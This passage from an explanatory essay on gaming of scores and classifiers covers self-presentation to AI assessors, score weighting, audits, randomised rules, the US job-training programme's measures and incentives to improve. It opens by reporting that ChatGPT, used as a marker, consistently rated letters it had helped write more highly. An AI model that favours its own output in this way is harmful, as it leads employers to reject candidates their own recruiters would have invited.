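Employers could instead have a language model judge the letters, but this may introduce a different error. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT mark the students' letters, it consistently gave higher marks to those it had helped write, although it wasn't told which these were. Human recruiters also thought these letters slightly better, so the higher marks may not be entirely due to bias. But the recruiters were no keener to interview the students who wrote them. An employer that used ChatGPT as a first filter might therefore reject students whom its own recruiters would have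 invited to interview.

### How people present themselves to an AI assessor

Applicants also change what they say about themselves when they think an AI will judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Half read that an AI would assess them, and half read that a person would. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.0 against 5.6) and less intuitive (4.2 against 4.8).

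The likely reason is that people think AI values analysis over intuition. Participants who expected an AI assessor believed this about it much more strongly than those who expected a human assessor believed it about the human, and those who believed it most strongly tended to describe themselves as more analytical. The belief may be wrong, since an employer can train a model to look for any trait. Participants in Kenya also guessed at what a secret formula rewarded, and often guessed badly.

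The effect also appeared among real applicants. Goergen and colleagues advertised the same event planner job twice on the freelance platform Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.4 for the AI and 4.0 for the human. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the platform, so this evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiments. In one of those experiments, people described themselves as more analytical when their assessor changed from a human to an AI, and as less analytical when it changed from an AI to a human.

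Choosing a higher number on a scale takes no effort, unlike writing a tailored letter in 2021, so under Spence's model an employer has little reason to trust the answer. The answers can still cause errors in a model trained on applicants who expected a human to read theirs, especially if some people adjust their answers more than others. In a representative American sample, younger people adjusted more, though Goergen and colleagues tested more than a dozen such differences, so this one could be due to chance.

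Employers often can't avoid the problem by not mentioning the AI. Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require organisations to disclose some uses of AI in assessment. Applicants may also guess that it is being used. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test, most suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, although the company had not mentioned one. People who suspected this more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the link was weak.

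## Ways to keep a score informative once it counts

Some of the gaming in the earlier cases was simple to fix. Central marking helped end the bunching in New York's exams, and a lower quota removed much of the filler at the Chinese company. But a college cannot make its places less desirable, and a lender cannot make its loans worth less to borrowers. Other remedies leave the reward for a good score unchanged and alter how much the score counts, how it is checked, what people know about the rule, how long a measure stays in use, or what it measures.

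### Giving the score less weight

Suppose a college sets the size of its scholarships by an admissions test. Applicants differ in ability and in gaming ability, meaning how far they can raise their scores with coaching that teaches them nothing else. The two are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and the college measures both from the average applicant. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, assume that people game more when the score carries more weight:

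score = ability + weight × gaming ability

The college wants each scholarship to match the applicant's ability, and it awards weight × score. Its average squared error is then

error = (1 − weight)² + weight⁴

The first term is the loss from giving the score too little weight, which leaves able applicants with scholarships that are too small. The second is the loss from gaming, which rises steeply with the weight because people inflate their scores more and each inflated point counts for more.

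| Weight on the score | Error after people respond | Weight that would best fit the new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the test) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 (naive) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 (repeated retraining) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 (commitment) | 0.29 | 0.74 |

Before the test counts, scores equal ability, so a formula fitted to the college's records gives the test a weight of 1. Once applicants start gaming the test, that weight works no better than ignoring the test. If the college refits its formula every year, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at 0.68. The college could do better by fixing the weight at 0.59. At 0.68 the formula fits its own data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit but immediately reduces gaming.

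The lower weight is hard to stick to. When applicants expect a weight of 0.59, they game less, so their scores are more trustworthy and the best weight for them becomes 0.74. Switching to 0.74 after the scores are in would cut that year's error from 0.29 to 0.26. But the next year's applicants would expect 0.74 and game more, and the error would rise to 0.37. The college therefore has to keep the weight at 0.59 every year, even though raising it would reduce that year's error, and an analyst who doesn't know why will report that the formula is badly fitted.

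Underusing the test is harder when colleges compete. One college among hundreds has little influence on how much coaching applicants buy, so underusing the test would make its admissions decisions less accurate without making scores much more informative. Frankel and Kartik expect competing colleges to end up at the retraining weight unless a government intervenes or the colleges act together.

In this example, commitment reduces the error by only 9% compared with retraining. The reduction can be much larger when the people best at gaming tend to be the least able. The advice can reverse if the college values gaming ability itself, perhaps because skill at preparing for exams helps in later courses. When a score combines several measures, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on those easiest to game, as the strategy-robust formulas did in Kenya. A credit score might rely more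 on the length of a person's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they are using this month.

Penalised regression is a standard method that keeps a model's weights small so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) show that small weights also limit the damage from gaming. In the simplest case, where everyone finds gaming equally hard, gaming makes every prediction too high by the sum of the squared weights divided by a measure of that difficulty. Ridge regression, a common version of the method, limits the sum of the squared weights.

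Hennessy and Goodhart's method can remove the error completely if the designer knows the manipulation cost. Like the strategy-robust method in Kenya, it chooses weights that allow for the gaming they will provoke, starting from clean records from before anyone had a reason to game. Suppose the clean records give a feature a weight of 0.75, and people who face a weight of 0.5 exaggerate that feature by 50%. A published weight of 0.5 then contributes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for each true unit, which matches the weight from the clean records.

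Correcting a score for gaming depends on knowing how hard gaming is and, for an exact correction, on everyone finding it equally hard. Neither was true in Kenya, where some people found gaming harder than others and the researchers needed months to measure how hard it was. Even with a perfect correction, people keep gaming. They gain nothing by it, because the model already allows for their exaggeration, but anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. A designer who cares only about accuracy ignores this wasted effort and chooses larger weights than a planner who counts it.

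Averaging several models can reduce the effort people waste on gaming a score. If one model puts all its weight on income and another puts the same weight on savings, their average puts half that weight on each. The effort wasted on gaming a feature rises with the square of its weight, so it falls to a quarter for each feature, and the total is half of what either model would cause alone.

### Checking claims and penalising false ones

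Giving a measure less weight also hurts honest people who would have benefited from it. A lender that can check what applicants say may be able to keep the full weight. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, work out how much checking this takes.

In their example, an applicant is one point short of getting a loan. The loan is worth 1 to the applicant and a rejection is worth 0. An applicant whom the lender catches lying ends up at −1, which is 2 worse than getting the loan. The cheapest honest way to gain the missing point is to earn a credential, at a cost of 0.6, since really raising their income would cost 0.8. The applicant could also overstate their income, at a cost of 0.3, or their assets, at a cost of 0.2. Checks raise the price of lying:

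full cost of a lie = cost of faking + chance of getting caught × 2

| Chance of getting caught | Earn the credential | Overstate income | Overstate assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The applicant lies about assets when the chance of detection is 5% and earns the credential when it is 40%. A chance of 20% for assets and 15% for income is enough to make lying no better than honesty. The lender has to check both, because if it checked only assets, the applicant would overstate income instead.

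The formula and the checks also depend on each other. If the lender doubled the weight on assets, an applicant could gain the same point with half the exaggeration, at a cost of 0.1, and the lender would need a 25% chance of detection to prevent it. Choosing which claims to check is hard when applicants have many ways to lie. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the problem is NP-hard if the lender has a fixed limit on inspections but manageable if it can buy as many as it wants at a set price.

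More checking is not always better, because checks sometimes flag honest people. Suppose honest applicants are flagged at a tenth of the rate at which liars are caught, and a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter everyone from lying. At that level, 2% of honest applicants are falsely accused. Raising the chance to 40% doubles the false accusations to 4% without preventing any more lies.

A lender can also choose between frequent checks with mild penalties and rare checks with harsh ones. A 20% chance of losing 2 and a 4% chance of losing 10 deter people equally well. Rare checks cost the lender less and lead to fewer false accusations, but each falsely accused person suffers more. If that person's harm grows with the square of the penalty, making the penalty five times as large does 25 times the harm to a fifth as many people, so the total harm is five times as great. Ebrahimi and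 Franceschetti conclude that a company that doesn't bear this harm will punish too harshly and check too rarely. In their model, when the temptation to lie grows, a planner who counts the harm should check more often and leave the penalty unchanged.

Some lying may remain even under the best policy, because people who lose little when caught are hard to deter. Checks can also drive people away instead of leading them to improve. If the applicant in the example had no honest way to gain the point, the lender would need a 40% chance of detecting the lie about assets to deter it, and the applicant would then go without a loan.

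These results come from theory and simulations, and they assume that applicants know how often the lender checks. More fundamentally, an audit can only catch false claims. A lender can compare a stated salary with a payslip, but pupils who have drilled on last year's questions have made no false claim. No-stakes tests can reveal the resulting score inflation in a school system, but they give no grounds for penalising a pupil.

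### Hiding or randomising the rule

When people can game a score without lying, its designer can make gaming harder by withholding information they would need. Secrecy worked in the Kenyan experiment because participants guessed badly, but real applicants can learn from repeated attempts and from each other. Randomness stays effective longer, since knowing that a rule includes a lottery doesn't help anyone predict the draw.

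Frankel and Kartik cite an argument by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg that random decisions can make a classifier more accurate and also reduce the effort people waste on gaming. In the earlier example, a college wants applicants with a true score of 60 or more and has ten applicants at each point on the scale. A place is worth 1 to an applicant, and faking a point takes effort equivalent to at least 0.1. If the college replaces its fixed cut-off with a lottery in which the chance of a place rises steadily from 0% at a score of 55 to 100% at 65, one faked point raises an applicant's chance by ten percentage points. That is worth 0.1, which is no more than the effort it takes even the best fakers, so nobody gains by faking. The lottery makes 25 mistakes on average, the same number as the best fixed cut-off.

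The lottery works less well when faking is easy. If the effort of faking a perfect score equals 20% of the value of a place, a lottery prevents faking only if it admits at most 20% of people with perfect scores. It would then turn away at least 80% of those who had earned their scores.

The strongest objection to randomness is that it treats equal people unequally. Two applicants who both score 62 each have a 70% chance in the college's lottery, so one may get in while the other does not. The college can reply that a cut-off which rewards faking is also unfair, and that a lottery at least gives both applicants the same chance. This reply will not satisfy an applicant who loses a place to someone with a lower score.

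Secrecy raises a different problem, because people can't find or challenge mistakes in a rule they can't see. It also favours applicants with inside knowledge, and it discourages improvement along with gaming. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) point out in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* that a student who knows which chapter carries the most marks can use that knowledge honestly, by studying the chapter.

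The fairness objection is much weaker when an organisation publishes the rule and randomises only the checking, because everyone knows what counts and faces the same odds. Tax authorities do this when they audit returns at random, as do teachers who draw twenty quiz words from a published list of 500. Hiding how often checks happen also gains the organisation little. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, people respond to the rate they expect, so if they underestimate a hidden rate, the additional checks deter nobody. Hiding the rate helps only for reasons outside the model, such as a particular dislike of unknown risks.

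### Replacing a measure once people learn to game it

A designer who can't prevent gaming can wait to see how people game a measure and then change it. The US Department of Labor did this for two decades with a job-training programme for poor adults. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) traces the changes.

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 gave more than 620 local training centres wide freedom over whom to admit and how to train them. The centres were supposed to raise trainees' long-term earnings, but measuring that effect is expensive. A randomised trial at 16 centres took seven years and cost about $21 million. The US Department of Labor therefore judged centres mainly on the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme, and gave extra money to centres that beat a target.

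Centres had already learned to game this measure under an earlier programme, when no money depended on it. They decided when a trainee officially left, so they kept unemployed people enrolled, in some cases for two or three years after their last contact. The new programme required centres to remove anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

Within the 90 days, centres on average removed trainees with jobs as soon as training ended, removed others on the day they found work, and kept the rest until the last permitted day. Without this timing, their employment rates would have been about 20% lower. If a centre was far above its annual target, or too far below to reach it, it removed its remaining unemployed trainees before the year ended so that they wouldn't count against it the next year. If it was just above the target, it delayed removing them.

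*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* concludes that this gaming undermined the programme's real goal. The centres that gamed the most produced the smallest gains in earnings per trainee, perhaps because staff who were tracking dates had less time for training.

In 1990 the department began to measure employment and earnings three months after trainees left. When Courty and Marschke surveyed centre managers, nine of the eleven who answered questions about the change said that staff now kept in touch with trainees until the three months were up. Some paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and some pressed employers to keep a trainee on. One centre phoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. The managers said the help stopped after three months. Some of it may have led to lasting jobs, but some probably only kept trainees in work until their employment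 was measured.

The department also dropped a measure of cost per employed trainee in 1990, because it had discouraged longer training. In 2000 a new law extended the follow-up to six months, added a survey of trainees and employers, and introduced a comparison of earnings before and after training. The comparison was meant to stop centres from choosing applicants who would have found work anyway. But it can make useless training look effective, because people often enter training just after their earnings have dropped, and those earnings tend to recover anyway.

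Each change closed a known loophole, and a longer follow-up is harder to manipulate than a check on a single day. But the main revisions came about ten years apart, and a longer follow-up makes managers wait longer to learn how they are doing. Frequent changes would make years difficult to compare. Gaming may not explain every revision. For example, companies that sold classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure.

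The history shows why designers can't choose a safe measure in advance. Suppose that, before any money is at stake, the centres with the highest employment rates also raise earnings the most, so the employment rate looks like an excellent measure. Once centres are paid for it, those that are good at timing can rise to the top, and the relationship may weaken or reverse. In *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), Courty and Marschke treat it as evidence of gaming if a measure's correlation with the true goal falls after the measure starts to count. The later *A general test for distortions in performance measures* applied the idea to a public organisation and found evidence consistent with distortion. The test requires measuring the true goal both before and after the change, which few organisations do.

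Courty and Marschke also suggest that the department could slow the cycle by checking each trainee's employment on a random date within a long window. A centre would have no particular day to prepare for, so its best strategy would be to keep people in work throughout.

### Scoring what people can raise only by improving

The remedies so far try to reduce gaming or its effects. A designer might instead look for a score that people can raise most easily by improving at what it is meant to measure. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out when this is possible.

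Suppose a teacher grades pupils on a test and on homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each score. An hour spent memorising old test answers adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour spent copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, memorising is the best use of an hour. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the average, while memorising or copying adds only 1.5, so pupils study. Studying is the best use of an hour whenever the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds.

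Now suppose that memorising and copying add 5 points each. A pupil who spends half an hour on each gains 2.5 points on both measures, which beats an hour of study whatever the weights are. Kleinberg and Raghavan show more generally that no sensible rule can encourage study if some mix of other activities achieves at least as much on every measure with less effort. The teacher then needs a new measure, or a way to make copying harder.

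The teacher in this example knows what each hour of effort does, but most designers don't and can't learn it from ordinary records. Children with many books at home do better at school, but that doesn't show whether giving a family more books would help. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out causes and effects. Anyone with a reliable method for finding such rules could use it to work out which features cause the outcome. A school that wants to reward improvement therefore has to run experiments or rely on strong assumptions.

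In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) take the second route. They assume that people who change their features become as likely to succeed as others who already had those features. The best cut-off then lies between the one for people who never respond and the one for people who only game. For the college where every applicant can add up to ten points, that means between 60 and 70. A college that set the cut-off at 70 might reject people who had really reached the standard. But the assumption fails for a family that buys books and never opens them, so the college would still need to know whether applicants were improving or only gaming the score.

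People can either improve or fake many of the features that a score uses. If faking a point takes less effort than earning one and people apply only once, they will fake it. Huang and colleagues show that this can change when people face a series of tests, because skill carries over to later tests and faked points don't. Suppose a point takes 3 units of effort to earn and 1 to fake, people keep 90% of their skill until the next test, and they value effort saved then at 90% of effort saved now. Earning a point today saves 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 units later, so the net effort is 0.57, which is less than the effort of faking. If people kept only half their skill, the net effort would be 1.65, and no series of tests could lead them to improve.

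The cost must be low enough, and the tests must also have the right difficulty. In the model, passing brings better opportunities to learn, such as more attention from a teacher. If a test is too easy, people fake part of the score and rely on those opportunities to catch up. If it is too hard, they fake all of it or give up. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a series of tests with properly spaced difficulty levels can lead people to any level by honest effort alone. The proof assumes that people plan far ahead and know all the costs, which is unlikely for a teenager revising for a quiz. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies the related problem of setting reachable targets that lead to the most improvement.

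Whether people actually improve or just game the score also depends on how well an institution checks. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, more frequent checks were enough to get the loan applicant to earn the credential instead of lying.
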